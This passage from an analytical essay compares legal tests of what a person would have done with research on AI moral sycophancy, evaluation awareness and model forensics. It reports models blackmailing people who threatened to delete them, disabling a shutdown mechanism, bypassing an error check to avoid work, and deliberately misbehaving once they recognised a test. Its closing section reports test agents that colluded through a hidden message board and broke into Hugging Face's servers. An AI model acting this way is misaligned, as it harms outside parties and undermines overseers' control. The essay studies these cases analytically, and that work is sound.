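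The researchers took 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. In each conversation, a simulated user described a dilemma, gave one consideration for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the two considerations, whether the user gave them in one message or two, and whether the user favoured the action, opposed it or expressed no view. Some users added an irrelevant remark about the weather, and others added a relevant fact. For instance, after the model advised a user to expose a holiday resort's bad practices, he might reply that he had no internet connection and was leaving in two hours. With four models and some changes in capitalisation, this made 48,000 conversations.

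The weather did not affect the models' judgements, but none of the four models passed every test. Reordering the considerations changed 13% to 22% of judgements, depending on the model, and splitting the considerations across two messages changed 10% to 24%. When the user stated a view, judgements moved towards it by up to 6.5% on average. The models' justifications changed along with their conclusions, and Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. If the AI agent also adapts its reasoning to the user's view, a well-argued refusal may be poor evidence that it would have refused a manager who took the other side.

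Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, but cost limited them to one seed for each model. If a dilemma is finely balanced, a tiny difference could change the answer. Repeating the same conversation several times unchanged would show how often this happens, and only changes beyond that rate should count against the model.

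One might also object that the order of considerations and the user's opinion are sometimes relevant. People often save their strongest point for last, and someone who has lived with a problem may know things he hasn't mentioned. This objection is stronger for the user's opinion than for the order of two fixed considerations, and it hardly applies to whether the considerations arrive in one message or two.

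Passing such tests would not prove that a model reasons well, since one that always advised against acting would be consistent. The researchers therefore included relevant facts, to which a good adviser should respond. Their approach is stricter than Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard, which requires only one successful reaction to a reason, so a model could meet that standard and still change its advice because of the order of two sentences.

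### Intent or confusion

Even if the reruns confirm that the AI agent usually writes the false invoice, it may have known that the invoice was false, or it may have mistaken the manager's request for a routine correction. Researchers have begun to call investigating such questions model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses Rohin Shah and colleagues' distinction between misalignment, in which a system knowingly violates the user's intent, and a mistake, in which it causes harm without realising.

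An agent's reason for an action affects what the developer should do about it. If an agent deleted the code that monitors it because it was trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that asks for permission before any deletion may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will probably find a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

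In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated an apparent case of self-preservation. Models working on maths problems had disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. They reported that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown instruction. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models stopped disabling the mechanism.

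This result counts strongly against the idea that the models were determined to keep running, because a clearer instruction should not have removed such a motive. It is weaker evidence against a slight preference for continuing, which a firm instruction might override. Similarly, if the bookkeeper stopped writing false invoices once the owner told her that accuracy mattered more than the manager's wishes, she might have been confused about her duties, or she might have already known them and needed someone to insist.

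The post lists ten alarming acts for which researchers found a more innocent explanation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when they threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% after Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for its goals. This shows how much a sentence in the prompt can matter, though 18% is still a lot. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was so eager to finish users' tasks that it took risky steps they would not have approved. If it knew that they would object, this would be misalignment by the post's definition. The post lists only cases with reassuring explanations, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion of alarming acts have one.

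*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, describes a procedure for investigating why models behave badly and applies it in six environments. Investigators first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, without assuming that it is accurate. They then work out what each explanation predicts and change the environment to test the prediction. They cannot check their conclusion against the true motive, so they rely on several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

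In one of their cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to a software project and then save its work. The check found many old errors and blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix them, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions. In its chain of thought, it often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

If the model was avoiding effort, it should have cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it honestly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model tended to avoid effort, which we might call laziness.

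The researchers found it harder to tell whether the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. They let it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work, expecting that a model with something to hide would prefer a narrow review that missed the workaround. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but it may have misunderstood the choice, recognised the test or been unwilling to hide what it had done. An agent can also knowingly break a rule without caring who finds out, so the experiment tests for concealment more directly than for knowledge. The post concludes that the model was lazy and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but accepts that this could easily be wrong.

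Several experiments are better than one only if they don't share a flaw. If a model can detect that all of them are artificial, for example, they may all mislead in the same direction.

### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes tests of capability, which measure what a model can do, from tests of alignment, which have to establish what it will do. A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks the situation is a simulation without consequences. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a case of the second kind, in which Gemini models recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular bad action and deliberately took it. We therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that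 models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model several questions about where each transcript came from. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three main companies did better than its predecessors.

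These scores depend on more than an ability to recognise tests. The wording of the questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08. Which model produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the real-use transcripts seemed, and every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. A judge might therefore seem to detect tests when it is partly detecting another model's style. Li and colleagues proposed a correction for this, but it only partly solves the problem.

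Smaller, openly available models are worse at this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them on conversations from an earlier study, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Training a model to follow instructions improved its detection more reliably than making it larger did.

These models relied heavily on format to detect tests, since tests often look like exam questions and real requests usually don't. When Nayan and colleagues used material in which format no longer revealed which items were tests, the best score was only 0.622, and two of the stronger models fell to about 0.5. Those two classified nearly everything that looked like a test as a test, including requests from real use. This is somewhat reassuring for a firm that reruns a transcript of real work, because the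 transcript will still look like ordinary work. However, a simulated website or an oddly placed auditor could make the rerun look artificial.

### Saying so and acting on it

A model may detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models represented internally with what they wrote. At the best layer of each model, a linear probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet another model checked the outputs for signs of awareness and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts. The two measures were also only weakly correlated across prompts, at no more than 0.19.

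One interpretation is that models often recognise a test without saying so. Another is that the probe partly detected the style of the prompts, just as Nayan and colleagues found that many models' judgements partly reflected style. When Heidari and colleagues added the probe's pattern to the activations of some of the models, those models mentioned evaluation more often, so the pattern probably has some connection with awareness. This result doesn't show that a model was aware of being tested every time the probe gave a high score.

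A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it is unaware of being tested. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says that it chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention being in an evaluation. It adds that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness, and that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones. The rate at which a model mentions tests can also change during training. Li and colleagues report that it rose from 20% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model may have recognised more tests, or only mentioned more of those it recognised.

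A model may behave the same way even when it is aware of being tested. Kimi K2.5 mentioned that the situation might be a test in fewer than 10% of its runs in the investment-email experiment. In those runs, it warned investors, refused or complied at almost the same rates as in the others. Aditya and Gerson suggest that it noticed an artificial setting without trying to influence the result. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) also found that stated awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour.

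These findings are less reassuring about what a model knows than about what it says. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't would reveal the effect of awareness only if the model was mostly unaware of the test when it didn't mention it. If it recognised the test equally often in both groups, the rates would be the same however strongly awareness affected them. Excluding the runs that mention a test, as Aditya and Gerson did, has the same limitation.

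Researchers can learn more by changing what the model believes about its situation and comparing the results. Garg and colleagues gave four models the same harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, with different notices at the start. A notice that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average compared with no notice, but raised refusals of harmless requests by only 3.9 points. A notice that the firm was logging replies to improve its product raised refusals of harmful requests by 2.5 points, and one that said an AI safety team would review the logs raised them by 7.1. The models were therefore responding to more than being recorded.

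Nayan and colleagues found that 35 open models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests in their original form, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. It is puzzling that both notices reduced compliance, but perhaps either one makes a request seem more serious. If so, some of the caution that notices of a test produce may have nothing to do with recognising a test. A model that works out for itself that it is being tested may also respond differently from one that is told.

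The effect varies between models and tasks. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of detection, behaviour and internal representation, and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. A firm can't tell from a detection score whether its agent behaves differently in tests, so it has to measure the behaviour.

Rerunning an AI agent under unchanged conditions helps check whether the reruns reproduce its original behaviour. Suppose an agent wrote a false invoice at work, but refuses in 299 of 300 unchanged reruns and in all 300 reruns with an auditor copied in. The original invoice may have been a very rare event, of the kind that 300 trials can easily miss. The reruns may also differ from the original situation in some way that matters, perhaps because a file is missing or because the agent can tell that nobody will ever pay the invoice. Until the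 investigator knows which explanation is right, the reruns are poor evidence about what the agent would have done originally with an auditor copied in, and the similar results don't show that an auditor makes almost no difference.

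## How courts decide what someone would have done

A court can't replay events to see what someone would have done, yet it has to reach a verdict on the evidence the two sides bring. Some courts ask what the particular person would have done and accept that the answer will be uncertain. Others ask what a hypothetical reasonable person would have done, or have dropped the question because they think nobody can answer it. The choice of approach affects who suffers when a court is wrong.

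### The policeman at the elbow

Many insanity defences have two branches. One excuses a defendant whose mental illness kept him from understanding what he was doing or that it was wrong. The other, the control test, excuses a defendant who understood but could not stop himself. Courts applying an older form of this test asked whether he had acted on an irresistible impulse, and lawyers often tried to settle this by asking whether he would have done the same with a policeman at his elbow.

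The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *People of MI v Damon Andrew Jackson* (2001), traces the question to a story about the English judge Lord Bramwell. A witness testified that a prisoner had once killed a cat on an impulse he could not resist. The judge asked whether the prisoner would have killed it if a policeman had been present. The witness said no, and the judge replied that the impulse was apparently irresistible only when no policeman was there.

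A 1950 US Army manual gave three criteria for an irresistible impulse arising from a compulsive neurosis: the act had to fit a recognisable neurotic pattern, it had to relieve a mounting tension, and the soldier had to be someone who would have done it even with a policeman at his side. The third criterion has the same ambiguities as the question about the bookkeeper and the auditor. In *United States v. Kunak*, a 1954 US military appeal, Judge Brosman describes how a psychiatrist misapplied it to Kunak, a soldier who had shot someone dead. The psychiatrist thought Kunak would have held back if a policeman had been about to stop him, but the manual meant a policeman who would detect and arrest him. Kunak had a better case on that reading, because he fired in broad daylight with military police in the area and did not try to escape. Brosman still saw no reason to overturn the conviction, partly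 because Kunak's own lawyer knew about the ambiguity and had not asked the court to clear it up.

The manual also claimed that no impulse is irresistible if a person can resist it when he is likely to be caught. Fischer and Ravizza's view that reactivity is "all of a piece" has a similar implication. Both are weak because resisting an impulse for two minutes in front of a policeman may be much easier than resisting it alone every evening. By 1967, a US military court had held in *United States v. Goldberg* that telling a court-martial to treat the test as decisive was an error.

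Michigan's statute excuses people who, because of mental illness, lack "substantial capacity" to conform their conduct to the law, so a defendant doesn't have to show that he had no control at all. In the 2001 case, a man had abused his young son, and his own expert agreed that he would not have done it with an armed court deputy in the room. The trial judge said that this did not settle the matter but would make insanity difficult to demonstrate. The Michigan Court of Appeals thought the judge had given this testimony too much weight. It is strong evidence that a defendant lacked control if he would have acted even with a policeman beside him, but he may also have lacked control if he would have waited until the policeman left, because even people with very severe compulsions can briefly put off acting on them.

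The court upheld the conviction anyway. The man had said that he could control himself in front of people, nobody had seen him harm his son, and he had taken the boy to the bathroom so that others in the house would not hear. Most of this evidence amounts to the policeman test with the family in place of the policeman. Someone who could control himself only while others were watching would have left much the same record. A better reason for the result is that Michigan requires the defendant to prove insanity, so he loses if the evidence fits sanity and insanity equally well. In a later case, the Michigan Court of Appeals (2019) listed the ability to hold back until the threat of immediate detection has passed as a factor that counts against insanity. The earlier opinion had warned against reading much into that ability.

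### When the experts and the conduct disagree

Marmion Pollard was a Detroit police officer whose wife and small daughter were murdered by a neighbour in 1956. Two years later he tried to rob a series of banks. Chief Judge McAllister (1960), in *Pollard v. United States*, reports that all the experts who examined him thought either that he had acted on an irresistible impulse or that the evidence pointed that way. The psychiatrists believed that he felt guilty and unconsciously wanted to be caught and punished. The trial judge disagreed and convicted him, because Pollard's conduct suggested that he very much wanted to get away.

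The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed the conviction. Once the defence had raised a reasonable doubt about Pollard's sanity, the prosecution had to remove that doubt, but it had called no expert who thought he was sane. McAllister held that acts that look rational are not evidence of sanity when everything else points to mental illness. He also doubted that Pollard's acts were rational. Pollard was an intelligent officer who knew how criminals work, but he walked into banks he had never seen before, and in one of them an official grabbed him from behind. He said he needed $5,000 for a house, though he was better off than most of his colleagues.

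After failing to rob two banks in one day, Pollard planned to rob a third, but decided against it because it had so many windows that he thought he would probably be caught. This fits badly with the experts' theory, since it is about as close to a real policeman test as ordinary life comes. McAllister mentions the episode without explaining how it fits with an irresistible impulse. It suggests that Pollard could resist at least when the risk was obvious, but doesn't show that he could have resisted at the other banks. A test based only on whether an impulse was irresistible also makes no allowance for a man who could have resisted it, but only with great difficulty.

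A committee chaired by Lord Atkin recommended adding irresistible impulse to England's insanity rules, as Radzinowicz and Turner report, but Parliament did not add it. Instead, the Homicide Act 1957 reduced murder to manslaughter if an abnormality of mind had substantially impaired the killer's responsibility. In *Regina v Byrne* (1960), the defendant had strangled a young woman and said that he could not resist violent sexual impulses. Lord Parker held that the jury could take this into account. He accepted that science could not prove the step from "he did not resist" to "he could not resist", or measure how hard it had been to resist. Jurors therefore had to decide the question "in a broad, common sense way", and they could reject the medical evidence if other evidence outweighed it.

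This lets a verdict reflect how much control the defendant had, but it relies heavily on the jurors' common sense. Psychiatrists and students also relied on common sense when they wrongly predicted that almost nobody would obey Milgram's experimenter.

### Why US federal law dropped the control test

According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 636 Insanity Prior Law*, federal appeals courts across the United States had adopted a test from the Model Penal Code, a set of model rules for legislatures. Like Michigan's statute, the test excused defendants who lacked substantial capacity to conform to the law. John Hinckley shot President Reagan, and in 1982 a jury acquitted him by reason of insanity. Mossman, in *United States v. Lyons*, describes the shock, outrage and calls for reform that followed.

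In a statement on the insanity defence, the American Psychiatric Association said that the line between an irresistible impulse and an impulse not resisted was probably no sharper than the line between twilight and dusk. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit quoted this in April 1984, when it ruled that defendants could no longer plead insanity on the ground that they could not control their conduct. Prosecutors had charged the defendant, Robert Lyons, with obtaining narcotics by fraud after he became addicted to prescribed painkillers. He wanted to argue that the drugs had damaged his brain and left him unable to obey the law.

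Judge Gee (1984), in *United States v. Lyons*, wrote that most psychiatrists no longer believed they could measure self-control. He thought that asking jurors to speculate about it encouraged invented defences and mistaken verdicts. He added that most psychotic defendants who lacked control would also fail to understand that their acts were wrong, so they would still have a defence. Federal prosecutors then had to prove sanity beyond a reasonable doubt, which he thought was almost impossible under a test of self-control. He concluded that, until science improved, the law should treat every criminal impulse as resistible, even when the person had not resisted it.

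Congress made a similar change for all federal courts later that year. English (1988) explains in *Light Between Twilight and Dusk* that the Insanity Defense Reform Act of 1984 ended every excuse based on impaired control and kept a defence only for severe impairments of understanding. The Act also required defendants to prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence. This requirement would by itself have relieved prosecutors of the task that worried Gee, so it weakens his argument for ending excuses based on impaired control. The Act applies only to federal cases, so Michigan could keep its control test.

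Dissenting in *United States v. Lyons* (1984), Judge Rubin argued that the question of whether someone deserves blame remains even when good expert evidence is scarce. Jurors already have to infer intentions and judge how a threat affected a defendant who claims coercion. He also thought that people greatly overestimated the abuse of insanity pleas. In a Wyoming study, several groups, including legislators and police, guessed that between 13% and 57% of criminal defendants pleaded insanity. About one in 200 did, and only one of those 102 defendants was acquitted on that ground.

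The psychiatrists' comparison supports less than Gee concluded from it. People can tell noon from midnight even though nobody can say exactly when twilight becomes dusk. Likewise, some defendants may plainly have been unable to control themselves, even if most cases are unclear. Rubin does not explain how jurors would recognise these defendants, and without a reliable method jurors would sometimes excuse people who could have stopped. But Gee's rule wrongly denies an excuse to every defendant who understood what he was doing but could not stop. Lord Parker had also accepted that science could not answer the question, but he left it to the jury.

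### Robert Alton Harris

The difficulty remains even with a great deal of evidence about one person. In 1978 Robert Alton Harris and his brother took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego, planning to use it in a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys in an isolated place. Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, describes Harris as cold and calculating, and notes that he later thought about taunting the victims' families. Agule also describes Harris's horrendous childhood, in which his parents and public institutions abused and neglected him.

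The evidence about whether Harris could respond to reasons was mixed. He had a plan, and he killed where nobody was likely to see. He would presumably not have fired with a policeman beside him. But his lawyers argued that abuse and his mother's drinking during pregnancy had damaged his brain. Governor Pete Wilson denied him clemency, citing Harris's ability to plan and to understand the consequences of his actions, and California executed Harris in 1992.

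Agule argues that Harris's history had impaired his sensitivity to risk and his empathy. If so, his planning shows less than it seems to. A man who picks an isolated spot is responding to the chance of arrest, but that tells us little about whether he could have treated a boy's fear as a reason to stop. To learn that, we would want to know how he had treated people when he risked nothing by hurting them. Even a record of consistent cruelty would not show whether he was unable to respond to their fear or did not care to.

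His childhood may also be evidence that his capacities were damaged when he fired, or it may lead people to think that anyone with such a childhood might have become a killer, which is a counterfactual about other people. Agule accepts the first use but denies that history has any further, fundamental role in deciding who is responsible. For Agule, responsibility depends on what a person was able to recognise and do at the time.

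### What a patient would have chosen

Courts also have to judge what someone would have chosen in civil cases. In 1959 a surgeon in Washington operated on the back of Jerry Canterbury, who was nineteen, without telling him about a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed a day later and became paralysed from the waist down. A patient who sues for a failure to warn usually has to show that he would not have had the operation if warned, because otherwise the doctor's silence did not cause the harm.

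In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia held that jurors should ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided if told of the significant risks. The court distrusted a patient's own testimony that he would have refused treatment, because he is answering a hypothetical question after the risk has come true and may be bitter about it. It thought his answer would be little more than a guess. The patient may still testify, but his testimony is not decisive.

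The court had good reason to worry, because people often mispredict their own behaviour even when they have no money at stake. A reasonable-person test also gives jurors something they can examine, such as how bad the pain was, how large the risk was and what other treatments were available. However, causation depends on what this patient would have done, not on what a reasonable person would have done. Suppose a hundred patients suffer a harm their doctor didn't warn them about, and twenty of them would have refused the operation if warned. If all hundred say they would have refused and the court believes them, eighty people win who should have lost. If the court decides that a reasonable person would have accepted, all hundred lose, including the twenty who would have avoided the harm if warned. Those twenty are likely to be people with unusual fears or priorities, such as a violinist who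 would put up with a great deal of pain to avoid a slight risk to her hand. A jury could consider her profession when applying the test, but would find it harder to take account of a purely personal dread.

For this reason, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma rejected the reasonable-person test of causation in *Scott v. Bradford* (1979). The court asked instead whether the actual patient would have refused, since a patient's right to decide includes the right to decide differently from other people. This test protects patients like the violinist, but it again relies on the patient's own unreliable testimony about what they would have done.

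Under the Civil Liability Act 2002, courts in New South Wales, Australia, also consider what the actual person would have done, but they may not hear what she has said about it since she was harmed, unless the statement goes against her own interest. The exception makes sense because an admission that she would have had the operation anyway is better evidence than a claim that she would have refused. Courts must otherwise rely on evidence such as what the patient asked her doctor, how badly she needed treatment and which risks she had accepted before. This seems the best of the three rules, though an honest patient who never mentioned her fears to anyone may have almost no evidence to support her claim.

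### Entrapment and the person before the police arrived

A defendant who pleads entrapment admits the act but says that government agents induced him to commit it. In US federal courts, the outcome usually depends on whether he was predisposed, meaning roughly that he was ready and willing to commit the crime before the agents approached him. The agents may have created the disposition that prosecutors claim he already had.

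In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a farmer in Nebraska, ordered two magazines containing photographs of nude boys, which was legal until the law changed soon afterwards. Government investigators found his name on the seller's mailing list, and for 26 months they wrote to him, posing as five organisations and a pen pal. Some of the letters presented such material as a matter of free expression. In 1987 he ordered an illegal magazine from them, and they arrested him. When they searched his house, they found no illegal material of this kind except what the government had sent.

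The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). The majority held that prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was predisposed before the government first contacted him. His earlier order showed an interest in such pictures, but not a willingness to break the law to get them. The letters might have made him willing by the time he placed the illegal order. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in dissent that investigators had offered him illegal material only twice, and he had ordered it both times. She thought the earlier letters were not inducements to commit a crime, and that a jury could reasonably find him predisposed.

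The investigation worked like Martin's electro-fink, a device that makes a dead wire live just before a conductor touches it. Jacobson's order shows his disposition in 1987, after the letters, but it is much weaker evidence of his disposition in 1984. Only a disposition he already had before the letters could show that he would have committed such a crime if the government had left him alone. O'Connor's point still has some force, because most people would not have placed that order even after 26 months of letters. But this shows that Jacobson was easier to persuade than most people, not that he was already willing.

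Other courts have tried to avoid examining the defendant's earlier state of mind. In *People v. Barraza* (1979), the Supreme Court of California asked whether the police had behaved in a way likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to commit the offence. Under this test, police can know in advance what they must not do, and prosecutors have less reason to bring up the defendant's past. But it can let off an experienced dealer who would have sold the drugs without any pressure, and it can convict someone unusually lonely or suggestible who gave in to an approach most people would have ignored. Judges and jurors also have to estimate how a normal person responds to pressure, which Milgram's forecasters did badly. These problems may be acceptable if the purpose is to restrain the police. As a way of finding out what this defendant would have done, however, the test has the same defect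 as the reasonable-patient test, since it substitutes a normal person for the actual one.

### Character as evidence of a single act

The predisposition test makes the defendant's past important, though rules of evidence are usually meant to keep it out. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors generally may not argue that a defendant has a bad character and therefore probably committed this crime. They may use an earlier act for another purpose, such as showing that he knew how to open a certain kind of safe. Both the federal rules and England's Criminal Justice Act 2003 also make exceptions, such as allowing courts to hear about previous convictions for child molestation when they try a similar charge.

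The usual defence of the restriction is that jurors would make too much of a bad record. Research on consistency gives this some support, since even a long record often predicts a single act poorly. But a weak predictor is still some evidence, and courts admit plenty of weak evidence. In *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, Pundik proposes a deeper reason for excluding a bad record. He distinguishes evidence that an act leaves behind, such as a bloodstain, from predictive evidence, which is a fact about a person used to infer that he is likely to act in a certain way. One example is using a neighbourhood's high rate of gun crime to help convict someone who lives there.

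Pundik imagines that Stephen has been exposed to radiation that always causes blotches on the skin and, in 80% of people, an irresistible urge to attack others. Somebody has committed an assault, and the prosecution wants to use Stephen's blotches as evidence that he did it. If the radiation made him attack, he did not act freely and is not to blame. If it did not, the 80% figure has no bearing on what he did, and using the blotches as evidence would mislead the court.

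Suppose that anyone in Stephen's position would have had a 1% chance of freely committing such an assault, including the 20% of exposed people who feel no urge. The blotches greatly raise the chance that Stephen attacked someone. But the chance that he did so freely is now 20% of 1%, or 0.2%, which is lower than before anyone noticed the blotches. A hospital that wants to restrain him should consider the chance that he attacked someone at all, while a court that wants to blame him should consider the chance that he did so freely.

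Bloodstains do not raise this problem, because the attack caused the stains and not the other way round. Evidence of opportunity does not raise it either. If one of two suspects is completely paralysed, we can rule him out without supposing that being able to move causes people to commit murder. Evidence of motive is a harder case. Pundik would allow evidence that a defendant had a reason to steal if the defendant claims that he had none, but doubts that courts should use a defendant's poverty to show that he probably stole.

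The argument works for radiation because the urge is irresistible. It applies to neighbourhoods and previous convictions only if they also create an irresistible urge, and most people think they don't. Growing up among criminals may make crime more tempting or more familiar without taking away a person's ability to refuse. If so, more people from that neighbourhood may freely choose crime, and the crime rate is some evidence about a free act. Pundik calls this the partial-influence view.

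Pundik proposes that free acts have no probabilities at all. In his example, a man named Broyer stands outside a bank, torn between robbing it and walking away. If his choice is free, even someone who knew every fact about him could not say how likely he was to rob it. If he does rob it, we can explain this afterwards by his need for money, but if he had walked away, we could have explained that just as well by his respect for the law. Pundik claims that this theory would justify courts' hostility to predictive evidence, but not that any court has consciously adopted it.

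He also attacks the idea that a cause need only make its effect more probable. One assassin has a 90% chance of hitting a target but holds back when he sees a second, whose chance is only 50%. The second assassin fires and kills the target. He obviously caused the death, although his decision to shoot lowered its probability from 90% to 50%. This is a problem for anyone who defines causes as things that raise probabilities. But the partial-influence view doesn't depend on that definition, only on the more modest claim that a person's circumstances can make some free choices more likely than others.

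The theory also has consequences that are hard to accept. We predict one another's conduct constantly, and Pundik accepts that a predictable act, such as drinking coffee every morning, is not free in his sense. An honest bookkeeper who would reliably refuse would not be refusing freely either, though he could still praise her for having freely made herself honest. Pundik goes further than Adams, who denied that anything makes it true what Saul would freely have done, but allowed that he would probably have besieged the city. If Pundik is right, we cannot say even what someone would probably have freely chosen, and a court could not sensibly ask whether Jacobson would probably have broken the law without the letters. That seems a good reason to look for a less drastic justification, such as fairness to people who have already served their sentences, or the risk that jurors will convict a man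 for what he did last time.

### Reasonable doubt about free will

Criminal courts convict only when the prosecution has proved its case beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Free Will and Reasonable Doubt* (2009), the philosopher Benjamin Vilhauer applies a similar standard to retributive punishment, which deliberately harms people because they deserve it. He takes this kind of desert to require free will. Anyone who deliberately does serious harm to another person needs a justification that is beyond reasonable doubt. But there are serious philosophical arguments both for and against free will, so doubt about it is reasonable. Vilhauer concludes that retributive punishment is unjustified, even if people do have free will. His argument leaves open whether the state may detain dangerous people for other reasons, such as protecting the public.

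Vilhauer does not ask for certainty, so he can accept that jurors may convict on strong evidence although they could be wrong, and that a defendant can't escape conviction by pointing out that everyone's memories might be illusions. He thinks the doubt about free will, unlike the doubt about our memories, is a serious one that informed people hold after studying the arguments. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by the website PhilPapers, about 11% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is no free will. A juror who thought there was an 11% chance that the defendant was innocent should probably acquit. However, the share of philosophers who hold a view isn't the probability that it is true, and the majority, who were compatibilists, would say there is little doubt that people have the kind of control responsibility needs.

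A stronger reply is that courts apply the standard to the facts of a case, such as who fired the gun, and not to the principles behind the law. If every disputed principle had to meet it, the state might be unable to punish anyone for any purpose, since philosophers also disagree about whether it is right to harm one person to deter others. Vilhauer can answer that the standard exists to avoid seriously harming people who don't deserve it, and that this reason applies just as much to a doubtful principle as to a doubtful witness. That is a fair point against someone who supports a punishment only because the offender deserves it. But doubt about a principle is the same for every defendant, so it doesn't help a court tell one from another. The doubt that freed Pollard was specific to that case, and better evidence could have removed it.

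## Assigning responsibility for what AI agents did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. Their instructions did not include this. Someone who asks who was responsible may want to know what caused the agents to do it, whether an AI system can itself be answerable for what it does, or which people and firms should answer for the damage. These questions need different evidence. For example, an accident investigator can find out which valve failed without blaming the valve or knowing whether the manufacturer or the mechanic was careless.

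### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the researchers work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

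The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. According to the instructions, an agent that used any other approach would fail. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which means many agents had an impossible task, although nobody intended this.

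OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. While looking for ways to cheat, some found that they could leave messages for each other in a system that supplied software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this system as a message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

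The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

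An earlier draft relied on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the activity. A sample chosen this way will contain many agents that joined the intrusion and few that stayed out, so it is a poor guide to how often agents joined.

### What the agents were trying to do

In an early account cited in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts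 and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They hoped to find records on Hugging Face that would show them how to fool this scorer.

The investigators had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
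| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want records of other attempts because they contained answers or because they showed how the scorer had judged them.

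The agents were mistaken about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI did not use one that read transcripts, so agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out. Knowing this would have left most of them with little reason to attack Hugging Face if the scorer was their main concern. But many also hoped to gain credentials or were exploring, and those reasons would have remained. We can't tell from the table how many would have stayed out, because it only counts how many agents mentioned each reason.

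The list of reasons is probably incomplete too, since models' chains of thought often omit things that influenced their actions. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in some cases. An agent with that training might follow a request on the board without writing down why.

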